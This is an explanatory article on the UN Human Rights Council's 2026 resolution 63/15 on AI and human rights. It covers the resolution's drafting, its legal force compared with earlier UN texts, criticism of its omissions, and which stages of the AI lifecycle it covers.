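# The UN Human Rights Council's 2026 resolution on artificial intelligence: compliance with international law from design to use

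## The Human Rights Council and its first resolution on artificial intelligence

The United Nations Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, "Implications of artificial intelligence for the promotion and protection of human rights", at its sixty-third session in Geneva on 6 October 2026. The resolution affirms that international law applies to artificial intelligence (AI) from design to use, and asks governments to take human rights into account when they write their own AI rules. The Council had dealt with AI before, but only alongside other digital technologies.

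### The Council and how it makes a resolution

The Human Rights Council is the UN's main intergovernmental human rights body, which means that its members are states, whose diplomats speak and vote on instructions from their capitals. The General Assembly, where all UN member states sit, set it up in 2006, and CIVICUS's *Key highlights* notes that 2026 is its twentieth year. The Assembly elects the Council's 47 members for three-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region of the world. The Council can commission reports, appoint independent experts, send investigators to a country and adopt resolutions, but it cannot fine governments or impose sanctions. The Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights, a separate body of UN staff headed by Volker Türk, does much of the work that the Council orders.

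A resolution starts with a "core group", a handful of states that write a draft and steer it through the Council. They usually announce it at a meeting shortly before the session. At the meeting on 24 August 2026, the Council's President set a deadline of 1 p.m. on 24 September for all drafts, with extensions of a day at most, according to the United Nations' *Organizational meeting of the sixty-third session of the Human Rights Council*. Before the deadline, core groups hold open meetings, called "informals" in Geneva, where other delegations comment on the draft and propose changes. States that want to back the text can sign on as sponsors, even if they are not members of the Council. Six Latin American and European states sponsored the draft of the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022), and the asterisk beside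 each name shows that none of them was a Council member.

In the session's last days, the President calls up the drafts one at a time and a sponsor introduces each. A United Nations transcript from July 2026 shows Japan introducing a text on discrimination against people affected by leprosy. Before a draft is introduced, the UN secretariat works out what it would cost. Any Council member may propose an amendment or ask for a vote, which is decided by a simple majority of those voting. If nobody asks for a vote, the President declares the text adopted without one.

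The Council adopted resolution 63/15 by what diplomats call consensus, meaning that no member insisted on a vote. RTHK's *UN turns spotlight on risks posed by AI* (2023) reported that China and India dissociated themselves from the consensus on the Council's 2023 resolution on digital technologies but let it pass; China's delegate complained of "controversial content". Adoption without a vote is also the usual outcome. The Universal Rights Group, a Geneva think tank, counted 19 such adoptions among the 25 texts that the Council adopted in mid-2025. The lack of a vote on resolution 63/15 therefore shows that no government thought it worth a public fight, but it is weak evidence of how strongly any of them supported it.

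A Human Rights Council resolution is written as one long sentence whose subject is "The Human Rights Council". The preamble gives background and reasons, in paragraphs that mostly open with a participle such as "Recalling" or "Recognizing". In the preamble to its 2023 resolution, the Council recognised that digital divides "may reflect and amplify existing social, cultural and economic inequalities". The operative paragraphs follow, each numbered and opening with a main verb such as "affirms", "calls upon", "requests" or "decides". These paragraphs can assign tasks, for example by requesting a report from UN staff. Because preamble paragraphs assign none, delegations that dislike a sentence but can't get it deleted often settle for moving it there.

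### What human rights law asks of states

International human rights law consists of treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil people's rights. These are three separate duties, and a state can meet one while failing another.

The duty to respect a right means that the state must not violate it. If a police force uses facial recognition on a peaceful march and keeps a list of who came, the state itself is interfering with the marchers' privacy and freedom of assembly. It has broken the duty unless it can show that a law allows this and that the measure was necessary and proportionate.

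The duty to protect requires states to protect people from harm by others. Suppose a private employer screens job applications with software that marks down people from an ethnic minority. Although the state neither built nor runs the software, it still owes those applicants a law against such discrimination, an authority that can investigate it and somewhere to complain. Most AI systems come from companies, so much of the argument about AI and human rights is about this duty.

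Fulfilling a right takes positive action, and normally money. For example, a health ministry takes a step to fulfil the right to health when it pays for software to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis in district clinics with no radiologist. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights obliges each state to move towards full realisation of these rights as far as its available resources permit, so a government is not in breach merely because it can't yet equip every clinic. But the ban on discrimination applies immediately, whatever a state's resources, so a government would be in breach if it equipped only the clinics of a favoured ethnic group.

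The plainest source of such duties is a treaty, a written agreement that binds the states that have consented to it, usually by ratifying it. The two central human rights treaties date from 1966. They are the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which covers matters such as privacy, expression and fair trial. The two countries that lead in building AI have each ratified only one of them. The United States has ratified the covenant on civil and political rights but only signed the other, and China has done the reverse.

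Customary international law closes some of those gaps. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they accept them as law. The prohibitions of slavery and torture, for example, bind even states that never signed a treaty on the subject. Custom is hard to prove because anyone who relies on a customary rule has to show both that states follow it and that they do so because they accept it as law. Present-day AI is so new that states have little practice specific to it, and arguments from custom mostly apply old, general rules to the technology.

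Soft law refers to international texts that states agree on and that guide conduct without binding states as a treaty does. It includes the Council's resolutions, the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and the 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI adopted by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. A state does not break international law merely by ignoring soft law. However, the content of a soft-law text can later become binding. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was a non-binding General Assembly resolution in 1948, but states later turned most of its content into the two covenants, and lawyers now regard parts of it as customary international law. A soft-law text may also repeat a rule that is already binding, in which case the rule still binds states because of its original source.

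### How resolution 63/15 came about

The Council has adopted a resolution on new digital technologies and human rights every two years since 2019: 41/11 in 2019, 47/23 in 2021, 53/29 in 2023 and 59/11 in 2025. A core group of states, with South Korea prominent among them, steered the series. In 2023 the group also included Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco and Singapore, and it chose to focus that year's text on AI, according to GPD (2023), a digital rights organisation that followed the negotiations. South Korea's ambassador, quoted by RTHK, was already speaking that year of protecting rights "throughout the life-cycle of artificial intelligence systems". The latest resolution, the UN Human Rights Council's *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), passed without a vote on 7 July 2025.

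Meanwhile, in March 2024, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that the United States had drafted and more than 120 other states had backed (Mishra, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*, 2024). The resolution, too, covered human rights in the design, development, deployment and use of AI. The following month, three ambassadors in Geneva asked the Council's President how the Council could promote a human rights-based approach to AI and keep the digital divide from deepening (The Gambia, Luxembourg and the Republic of Korea, *Human Rights*, 2024).

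Largely different states took up the subject in 2026. At the meeting of 24 August, Bangladesh announced a draft on behalf of a core group that also included Egypt and Nepal. Its delegate said the group approached AI "first and foremost" with its potential in mind, wanted a text that could pass by consensus, and did not mean to duplicate existing work or create parallel mechanisms. Avoiding duplication also had a practical side, because the UN is short of money. The approved regular budget of the High Commissioner's office fell from $246 million in 2025 to $221 million in 2026, and the Council was holding a tenth fewer meetings than in 2024. Later in the meeting, according to the United Nations transcript, South Korea spoke for the older core group and announced a joint statement on technologies including AI, which would stress coherence across the Council's work and the use of existing processes.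 South Korea did not mention the Bangladeshi draft, but this emphasis seems to have been a hint about it, as the older group had its own meeting on digital technologies due within months.

When the session opened on 7 September, Türk called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI and set up independent verification of its safety. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) described countries arriving with competing proposals for governing the technology. The Council adopted the Bangladeshi and Egyptian text on Tuesday 6 October, a day before the session closed. It was one of the session's 37 resolutions, according to *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (Velez, 2026), a review for the International Commission of Jurists, a non-governmental organisation of judges and lawyers.

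Bangladesh seems to have led the initiative, with Egypt as its partner. A press release from Bangladesh's mission in Geneva credits the initiative to Bangladesh, and the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24 (2026) drew on it for a Bengali report whose headline means "UN adopts Bangladesh-led resolution on AI". Gomaa (2026), writing in Cairo, reported in *مصر تقود مبادرة لاعتماد أول قرار بمجلس حقوق الإنسان حول الذكاء الاصطناعي* ("Egypt leads initiative to adopt the Human Rights Council's first resolution on AI") that Egypt's mission had run the consultations. The two accounts are compatible. Bangladesh spoke for the group in August, and Velez also names it as the leader, while Egypt calls itself Bangladesh's partner.

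The mission's press release lists the whole core group: Algeria, Austria, Bangladesh, Egypt, Greece, Guyana, Kuwait and Nepal. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany counts 13 sponsors from four UN regions but does not name them. The eight core states already cover four of the UN's five regional groups, which are Africa, Asia-Pacific, Latin America and the Caribbean, and Western European and other states. If all eight were sponsors, none of the other five sponsors came from Eastern Europe.

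In the older series, the UN Human Rights Council's 2025 draft of *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* had 40 sponsors, 32 of them European if one counts Cyprus, Armenia and Georgia. The 2026 text had only 13, but it came mostly from states outside the usual group of European sponsors. Of the eight states in its core group, only Austria and Greece had sponsored the 2025 draft.

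### The sense in which it is the first

Resolution 63/15 is the Council's first detailed resolution dedicated only to the human rights impacts of AI systems, as the Institute for Ethics in AI's commentary notes. It is not the UN's first resolution on AI, because the General Assembly had adopted one two and a half years earlier. The Council had also given AI a large place in its 2023 text, but its earlier texts covered AI alongside other new digital technologies. Resolution 63/15 sets out the rights that AI puts at stake and the measures the Council wants states to take in response.

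The resolution has a long preamble and 23 operative paragraphs. The preamble first lists the treaties, earlier resolutions and other UN initiatives that the Council builds on. It then describes the benefits AI may bring, in areas such as health and education, and the rights it may harm, including privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression. It ends with principles such as human oversight, transparency and access to remedy, and with the need for developing countries to participate fully. In the opening operative paragraphs, the Council reaffirms that AI can both help and harm human rights and that international law applies to it. The Council then calls on states to consider human rights in their regulatory frameworks and to address the harm that AI systems do. Other paragraphs cover differing national capacities, participation and access to information about AI systems. Gomaa reports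 that the Council will hold a meeting on human rights, AI and capacity-building, with a report on its outcome.

The balance of subjects is close to what the core group said it wanted. Gomaa's list of the text's priorities includes the right to development, decent work, cultural and linguistic diversity, and the transfer of technology on agreed terms. In *HRC63* (2026), which the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR) published the day after the adoption, civil society organisations welcomed the attention to economic, social and cultural rights, to environmental harm, and to the concentration of AI development and its wealth. They wanted stronger language on groups that already face discrimination, and regretted that the text deals too little with AI-enabled surveillance and with the freedoms of assembly and association. These last subjects concern governments' own use of AI, and the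 core group had an obvious reason to treat them cautiously, because it had set out to get every government's assent.

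## What the resolution says about international law, and how far it binds

In resolution 63/15, the Council reaffirms that international law applies to the design, development, deployment, use and governance of AI, according to Yuval Shany's commentary for the Institute for Ethics in AI. La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), a Swiss news agency's report from the day of the adoption, describes much stricter terms, under which every stage of an AI must comply with international law, "de la fabrication à l'utilisation" ("from manufacture to use"), and states must ban any application that does not respect human rights.

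### What the clause covers

Shany's version is probably the accurate one. He formerly chaired the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. He also quotes the same five words, in the same order, from the resolution's preamble, where the Council refers to the "design, development, deployment, use and governance of artificial intelligence". That list does not include "manufacture", an odd word for software that the agency's reporter probably used as shorthand for design and development.

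The agency also seems to have made the text sound stricter elsewhere. According to La Télé's report, a human being must control every decision in which an AI plays a part. But in the preamble passage that Shany quotes, "meaningful human oversight" is listed among the things to promote, alongside transparency and access to remedies.

The reported ban is harder to dismiss. Shany's summary mentions no ban, only a call on states to take appropriate measures against the harm AI does to human rights. But in 2024 the General Assembly asked states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate lawfully, and UN drafters tend to reuse old sentences because states have already agreed to them. If the Council reused this one, a reporter could easily have described it as a ban. The reporter may instead have overstated the clause on international law.

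"Governance" is the least expected of the five words because it refers to what governments do about AI, not to the design, development, deployment or use of a system. If governance is covered too, a state's AI rules can violate international law. For example, a law ordering social media companies to filter out criticism of the president would violate freedom of expression, even if the filter were accurate.

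The Council also used the verb "reaffirms", which diplomats write when they repeat something they regard as settled. It therefore presented the clause as a statement of existing law rather than a new rule.

### Which law applies to AI

Shany thinks "international law" in the clause may include human rights law, international humanitarian law and the principles of the UN Charter. He counts the principles on business and human rights as part of human rights law. Those principles are soft law, and a sentence in a Council resolution can't make them binding, so they apply to AI in the same way as to mining or clothing.

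International humanitarian law governs how armed conflict is fought, and most of it applies only during a conflict. A commander who picks targets with the help of AI must still distinguish fighters from civilians, and must call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. But Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful while they are still studying, developing or acquiring it. This is about as close as existing treaty law comes to a duty at the design stage. The United States never ratified the protocol, although it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

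The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The prohibition applies whether or not software helped to plan the attack. In Articles 55 and 56, UN members also pledge to promote respect for human rights. That pledge binds all of them, including states that have not ratified both covenants, but it is too general to determine whether a particular AI system is lawful.

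### Whether "applicable" is weaker than "must comply"

For a state, the two phrases mean nearly the same thing. If a rule binds a state and covers what the state is doing, the state must comply with it. Suppose a border agency detains travellers because a program rates them as dangerous, and no official checks the rating. The prohibition of arbitrary detention applies, so the agency must comply with it and can't defend itself by blaming the program.

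The difference between "applies to" and "must comply with" matters a lot for companies. Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them, and a company that builds an AI system is not a party to any of them. "International law applies to the development of AI" is compatible with this, because the state still owes the duty, including the duty to regulate the company. La Télé's wording, "Every stage must comply with international law", sounds as if the developer itself could break a treaty. At present, international law binds private parties directly in only a few cases, such as individual responsibility for war crimes.

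The tougher version would also narrow a state's options after a breach. A state that breaks international law must stop the violation and repair the harm, but it can often choose how to stop. If police facial recognition cameras violate privacy because no law limits their use, the state can switch them off or pass a law restricting them to necessary and proportionate uses. A duty to ban every offending application would remove the second option.

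Neither phrase specifies what the law requires in a given case. Baker McKenzie's *International: The United Nations adopts its first resolution on AI*, a law firm's note on the General Assembly's 2024 text, described "the current indeterminate nature of international law on AI" as a central problem for developers. The same problem arose earlier with cyber operations. In 2013 a UN group of experts from 15 countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed that international law applies to states' use of information technology. Four years later a successor group ended without a report because its members could not agree how the law of self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict applies to cyberattacks.

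Agreement that existing international law applies to AI still has some value, although few governments disputed that it applies. A government that has joined the agreement can no longer argue with much credibility that AI is too new for the existing rules. It has to argue about what those rules require, which is a better debate to have.

### Comparison with earlier UN texts

The Council's 2023 resolution, 53/29, had a narrower legal clause. It called for "adequate explainability" of decisions made with AI, according to AFP's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency* (2023), and for AI systems to use data only in ways that human rights law allows. Morocco World News adds that this covered data from collection and sharing to archiving and deletion. GPD saw the text as a move "from diagnosis to a more substantive approach". The 2026 clause covers the whole system and more branches of law,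 but the older one was easier to use. An official can check whether a hospital deleted patient records when it should have, but must work out which rule is at stake before checking whether anyone has complied with "international law applies to development".

General Assembly resolution 78/265, adopted on 21 March 2024, is the most demanding of these texts. The Assembly emphasised that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted" throughout the life cycle of AI systems. It called on states, and where applicable others, to "refrain from or cease the use" of any AI system that is "impossible to operate" within the limits of human rights law, or that creates "undue risks" to those rights. It also recognised that AI used "in a manner inconsistent with international law" can cause harm. The South Centre (2024), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, lists the risks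 the Assembly named, including wider digital divides, discrimination, breaches of privacy and more accidents.

The word "impossible" excludes few systems, because almost any system can operate lawfully somewhere. Facial recognition software can track dissidents, but it can also unlock its owner's phone, so a government could keep using its system by arguing that lawful operation is not impossible. "Undue risks" covers more systems, although the Assembly did not define "undue". Summaries tend to drop both qualifiers. IAPP's *UN adopts first AI resolution focused on safety* (2024), a news item from an association of privacy professionals, says the Assembly told states to stop any use that violates or poses risks to human rights law, which would rule out much more.

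The Assembly's resolution was still only a request. Alper (2024) called it "nonbinding" in *UN General Assembly adopts first global resolution on artificial intelligence* and noted that China was among its sponsors. In *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 welcomed its long list of measures as "a useful menu of options for states and companies". That description is fair, since governments can choose which measures to adopt.

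The Council's 2025 resolution, 59/11, is five pages long in the official record. Legal detail on AI came a year later, in a report by the High Commissioner's office to the Council's 62nd session. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* says the report examines states' duties when AI is "designed, developed, procured, sold, deployed or operated". The five words in resolution 63/15 don't include buying or selling. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre describes the report, published on 18 June 2026, as clarifying obligations that states already have.

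Resolution 63/15 keeps the idea in these texts that the law covers AI from its design onwards. It mostly adds breadth. The Assembly's resolution 78/265 of 2024 expressly excluded military AI, whereas the clause in 63/15 includes humanitarian law and so covers an army's targeting software as well as a hospital's diagnostic software. This is only partly new, because in December 2024 the Assembly affirmed in resolution 79/239 that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI. "Governance" also seems to be an addition, since Mishra's account of resolution 78/265 names only design, development, deployment and use.

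Whether the new text is weaker depends on whether the Council kept the request to stop using unlawful systems. Shany's summary suggests it did not. If the request was left out, states accepted less on this point in 2026 than in 2024. That would be a notable step back, because the request was the closest the earlier texts came to Volker Türk's "red lines". The Assembly's 2024 request would still stand, but its omission from a later text would make it look less settled.

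### Can a non-binding resolution have legal effect?

The UN Charter mostly limits the General Assembly to making recommendations to states. The Human Rights Council, a subsidiary body of the Assembly, has no greater power. States therefore did not take on a new legal obligation by adopting resolution 63/15.

A resolution can nevertheless matter in law. Applied to resolution 63/15, the argument goes like this:

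1. Treaties and custom already bind states, whatever the Council does.
2. Those rules cover a state's conduct whichever technology it uses, so they cover its conduct with AI.
3. A state that accepts a resolution saying so accepts that the rules cover AI.
4. If states generally accept this and act accordingly, the resolution becomes evidence of customary international law, which also binds states outside the treaties.

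Nobody seriously disputes that states have existing obligations, and strong authority supports extending them to new technology. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that humanitarian law applies to all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". The European Court of Human Rights applied existing law to AI in *Glukhin v. Russia* in 2023. Nikolay Glukhin had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police identified him from pictures online, apparently with facial recognition, and seem to have used it again to find and arrest him in the metro. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression under a 1950 treaty, without needing a resolution on AI.

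That case also shows that the resolution adds little to existing rules if they already cover AI. A lawyer can cite the resolution against a government that denies they do, but the legal argument would still rest mainly on the treaty.

The step from acceptance to custom would add more, but it is much harder to make. The main authority is paragraph 70 of the same 1996 opinion, where the court said that General Assembly resolutions, even if they are not binding, "may sometimes have normative value". They can provide evidence of a rule, or of states' belief that a rule is law (*opinio juris*). Whether a resolution does so depends on its content and the conditions of its adoption, and a series of resolutions may show such a belief developing over time. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set clearer limits in its 2018 conclusions on identifying customary law. Under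 conclusion 12, a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself. It may be evidence of one or contribute to its development, but a provision reflects custom only if it corresponds to a general practice that states accept as law.

Two of the court's opinions show how the test works. In the 1996 opinion, the court found that a long series of General Assembly resolutions calling the use of nuclear weapons illegal did not establish that such use was illegal, because many states had voted against them or abstained. It noted that a number of states still relied on nuclear deterrence. In its 2019 opinion on the Chagos Archipelago, by contrast, the court gave great weight to the Assembly's 1960 declaration on decolonisation. No state had voted against the declaration, and the court considered its wording normative because the Assembly "affirms" that all peoples have the right to self-determination.

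Resolution 63/15 is more like the 1960 declaration in that the Council passed it without opposition and it affirms that law applies. But the 1960 text named a definite right, and dozens of colonies became independent in the years around it. It is hard to say what state practice would match "international law applies to AI", because the statement requires no particular action. A rule that governments must assess an AI system's effect on human rights before using it would at least be specific enough to test. Shany finds that the resolution's preamble mentions impact assessments, but as a way to help states and businesses identify harm, and states' practice is still patchy.

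The Council's small size is a further problem. The International Law Commission's commentary focuses mainly on resolutions of the General Assembly, which has about four times as many members. The United States, the largest developer of AI, was also absent, having stopped participating in the Council in 2025. ISHR lists it with Nicaragua among states that persistently refuse to cooperate with the Council's periodic review of each country's record. That the United States didn't object doesn't show that it accepted the clause.

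Even when a delegation is in the room, its silence is poor evidence of *opinio juris*, the belief that a rule is legally binding. The delegation may let a text pass because it thinks resolutions have no legal consequences. The United States has said for years, in standard statements at the General Assembly, that UN resolutions do not create rights or obligations under international law.

For this reason lawyers look at explanations of position, short statements in which delegations say how they understand a text they are allowing to pass. A state can use one to say that a paragraph adds no obligations, or to dissociate itself from the consensus. UN staff include these statements and the sponsors' remarks in the meeting's summary record. In the UN Human Rights Council's record for 7 July 2025, for example, Uruguay's delegate introduced a draft on an expert's mandate as "a procedural text",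 which would weaken any later claim that it created a new rule.

The best-known statements on AI are those in which China and India dissociated themselves from the 2023 resolution. They weaken any claim that states generally accepted that text as law. The two countries' objections are less clear, since Morocco World News reports that China gave no details. Both were Council members again in October 2026, and La Télé's report of the adoption mentions no dissociation by any state. If the summary record confirms that there was none, this would be a real gain over 2023, because two large AI powers would have moved from dissociation to acquiescence.

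A divided vote in New York seven weeks later does not undo that gain. In late November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), the draft states that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The vote does not show that 57 states reject that principle, because the sentence is almost identical to one the Assembly adopted without a vote in 2024. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports objections from the United States and the European Union, and attributes the division to the UN's role in discussions of AI. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft, which probably also reduced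 support for it.

Resolution 63/15 restates obligations that already bind states for other reasons, and makes it a little harder for them to deny that those obligations cover AI. The claim that it is evidence of a new customary rule does not hold at present, but could become more plausible if later resolutions repeat the clause and attach specific duties to it, and if states start to act on those duties.

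### Criticism of the wording

The civil society groups that found the text too thin on surveillance and on the freedoms of assembly and association say in their statement with ISHR that the use of AI for "surveillance and control purposes" is already a threat. Shany's summary supports their complaint about the text. The rights that he finds the resolution treats as at risk, openly or by implication, include privacy, freedom of expression and participation in public affairs, but not assembly or association.

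A defender of the text can reply that the clause on international law covers these freedoms. Articles 21 and 22 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protect them, and a list of examples in a resolution can't limit the rights in a treaty. The Council has also addressed surveillance in other resolutions. In its 2023 resolution on the right to privacy in the digital age, it noted with concern that "the increasing use of facial recognition and surveillance technologies" was likely to lead to discrimination. In 2025 it adopted a resolution on human rights defenders and new technologies, which ISHR itself called substantive.

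This is legally correct, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. A ministry official drafting an AI bill is more likely to read the UN's human rights resolution on AI than to work out the Council's position from its texts on privacy and human rights defenders. An official who finds little in that resolution about police cameras at demonstrations may well include little about them in the bill. People who organise protests also have a lot to lose from the omission, while governments lose nothing.

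Bangladesh and its partners also had little time, with about six weeks between announcing their draft and its adoption. The 2025 text on defenders took 12 informal sessions to negotiate, according to ISHR, and some states then proposed amendments to undermine it. A strong paragraph on surveillance would therefore have put the consensus at risk. Giving up that paragraph to keep the consensus makes sense if the Council will build on this first resolution, but much less sense if governments treat the subject as closed.

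The groups' other complaint is about emphasis. They find the language on people who already face discrimination too weak. The preamble does refer to people in vulnerable situations, "especially children and victims of racism" in Shany's summary, but when the Council mentions a group in the preamble, it isn't asking governments to do anything.

Shany calls the resolution a welcome development that "falls short in several ways". A year earlier, *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (Shany, 2025) argued for an international list of human rights written to address AI. By that standard, a clause that reaffirms existing law is modest. There is a respectable case for modesty, since negotiating a new list would take years and would give governments an opening to weaken rights that are now secure. But the 1966 covenants leave gaps. Neither specifies whether someone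 can insist that a person review their loan application after an algorithm has refused it, and reaffirming that the covenants apply to AI does not answer the question.

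## What "from design to use" covers

The Council listed five stages in resolution 63/15: "design, development, deployment, use and governance". Shany's account includes no definition of any of them. Elsewhere, governments have divided the life of an AI system into more stages, and they have not always agreed on where it begins, where it ends and whose work is part of it.

### The stages of the AI lifecycle

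The most influential definition of the AI lifecycle comes from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries that sets standards for economic policy. Its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, revised 2024) lists seven phases: plan and design; collect and process data; build a model or adapt an existing one; test and validate; deploy; operate and monitor; and retire. The phases "often take place in an iterative manner", so a company may go back to collecting data after a failed test, or retrain a system that people are already using. Anyone who plays an active role in the lifecycle is an "AI actor", including a town council that only operates software it bought.

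The table divides the process slightly further by separating release, when a developer makes a system available, from integration, when another organisation builds that system into its own product or procedure.

| Stage | A decision that can lead to a violation | Right at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | A hospital picks patients for extra care by their predicted costs, not by how ill they are | Health, without discrimination |
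| Data collection and labelling | A company copies millions of faces from social media without asking anyone | Privacy |
| Training | Engineers train a CV filter to imitate a firm's past hiring, which favoured men | Equal access to work |
| Testing | A developer measures how often a face-matching program is right on average, but not how often it is right about dark-skinned women | Non-discrimination |
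| Release | A firm offers an image generator that will undress real people in photographs | Privacy and, for children, protection from sexual exploitation |
| Integration | A criminal court relies on a translation program made for tourists | Fair trial |
| Use | Police arrest a man because a program matched his face, and check nothing else | Liberty |
| Monitoring | A platform ignores complaints that its filter deletes lawful posts in a minority language | Freedom of expression |
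| Withdrawal | A ministry shuts a system down and deletes the records that people need to challenge its decisions | Effective remedy |

Where a company makes the decision, the violation in the legal sense is the state's failure to protect people from it.

The example in the first row is real. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care by predicting what each patient would cost. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the software rated the Black patients as healthier. The study estimated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed the fault, because the software predicted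 costs well. The mistake was choosing to predict costs, which is a good reason to count design as part of the lifecycle.

### Where the main texts draw the boundary

Diplomats evidently don't treat UN lists of life-cycle stages as technical definitions, since the stages and their order vary from text to text. The UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which became resolution 78/265, has the longest list, with eleven stages: "pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning". The General Assembly's *Promotion and protection of human rights in the context of digital technologies* (2023), from three months earlier, has a different list, which runs from "conception" to "evaluation and regulation". "Regulation" is close in meaning to "governance",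 the fifth word in the Human Rights Council's list in resolution 63/15, so that word is less new than a comparison with the 2024 text suggests. The Council's 2021 list, "conception, design, use, development, further deployment", puts use before development.

None of the UN lists includes data collection as a stage, although in 2024 the Assembly called data "fundamental to the development and operation" of AI and asked governments to help reduce bias in datasets. In resolution 63/15, data collection therefore has to count as part of "development". This is a natural reading because nobody can develop a modern AI system without data. It also matches the view of the High Commissioner's office, which includes training data in the lifecycle, according to CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems*.

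The Council's list has no word for retirement, which the OECD and the General Assembly both include in the lifecycle. The OECD's older wording, reproduced in JD Supra's *AI Watch*, had only four phases and treated retirement as a decision someone might make during operation rather than as a separate phase. A ministry that destroys the records of a system it has switched off can still violate the right to a remedy, but an official working through the Council's five words would have no prompt to consider this.

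The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, took another approach in its 2024 Framework Convention on AI, which covers "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty doesn't define the lifecycle, but its explanatory report lists eight kinds of activity that closely follow the OECD's phases. The word "activities" means the treaty is about what people do to and with a system. The treaty excludes national defence. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights.

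A text that lists more stages doesn't necessarily cover more. The Assembly's resolution lists eleven stages and the Council's five, but only the Assembly's excludes military AI. Few lawyers would argue that resolution 63/15 doesn't cover testing just because the Council didn't mention it. The omission of sale, procurement and withdrawal matters more, because when a system changes hands or goes out of use, each organisation can most easily assume that another is responsible.

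### Chips, mines, data centres and data workers

The Swiss agency's phrase "from manufacture to use" raises the question of what counts as manufacture. Before anyone can use a large AI system, miners have dug up metals, factories have made chips, builders have put up data centres and people have spent months labelling examples by hand.

The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), which is voluntary, distinguishes three kinds of company: those that design, build, deploy and operate AI, those that supply them with money, chips, cloud computing or labelled data, and those that only use AI. The OECD places all three in the AI "value chain" and expects them to look for harm. The guidance excludes mining and the manufacture of hardware components because the OECD has separate guidance for those supply chains. Even specialists use the terms loosely, and *New OECD due diligence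 guidance for responsible AI*, a response by the civil society network OECD Watch, puts all three kinds of company in the "AI life-cycle".

On any sensible reading, the lifecycle includes data workers, because a person who marks thousands of violent images so that a model learns to recognise them is helping to develop it. Article 7 of the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights protects their rights to fair pay and safe and healthy working conditions. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the High Commissioner's office described this work as often exploitative in a 2025 report. According to García Salamanca's summary in *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the office explained in its 2026 report that the exploitation persists because companies collect data in one country, process it in another and deploy the system in a third, so no single state oversees the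 whole chain.

"From design to use" partly covers data centres. Running a model takes electricity and cooling water, so a data centre that drains a town's wells does harm through the operation of AI. Chips and minerals are harder to include. The Council's Advisory Committee (2025), a group of independent experts, did raise military technology's dependence on nickel, cobalt and graphite, and the long-term risk to the right to a healthy environment. But cobalt also goes into telephones and cars, and hardly anyone would call mining it "the development of artificial intelligence".

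Shany's commentary for the Institute for Ethics in AI shows that the Council considered some of this, since the preamble to resolution 63/15 mentions labour standards and the environment. A cobalt miner loses little legal protection by being outside the lifecycle, because the state where the mine lies must protect him from forced labour and unsafe work whether the metal ends up in a chip or a car battery. But his working conditions may get less scrutiny, because an AI developer that checks only its own system's lifecycle will not examine the mine.

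### How a design can comply before anyone is harmed

A human rights case usually starts with a person and something that a state did to them or failed to prevent. If engineers at a private company in Lyon design a program to predict which prisoners will reoffend, they haven't harmed anyone yet, and they aren't parties to any treaty. So it is puzzling that international law could apply to their design.

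The best solution relies on foreseeable use:

1. A state must take reasonable steps to prevent violations within its jurisdiction that it knows about or ought to know about.
2. A design largely settles how a system will treat people when they use it as its makers expect.
3. Experts can therefore foresee some violations from the design, especially if similar systems have already caused them.
4. Many of those violations are much harder to prevent once the system is in use.
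5. A state that waits for a victim has therefore not taken reasonable steps. It must act on the design, by changing its own plans or by making a company change theirs.

On this argument, a design can't obey or break international law by itself, so calling it compliant means that people can use the system as intended without violating anyone's rights, and that the state has done enough to make sure of this. Similarly, under building law, an inspector can reject plans for a theatre because they show no fire exits, even though the theatre hasn't been built and nobody has been hurt.

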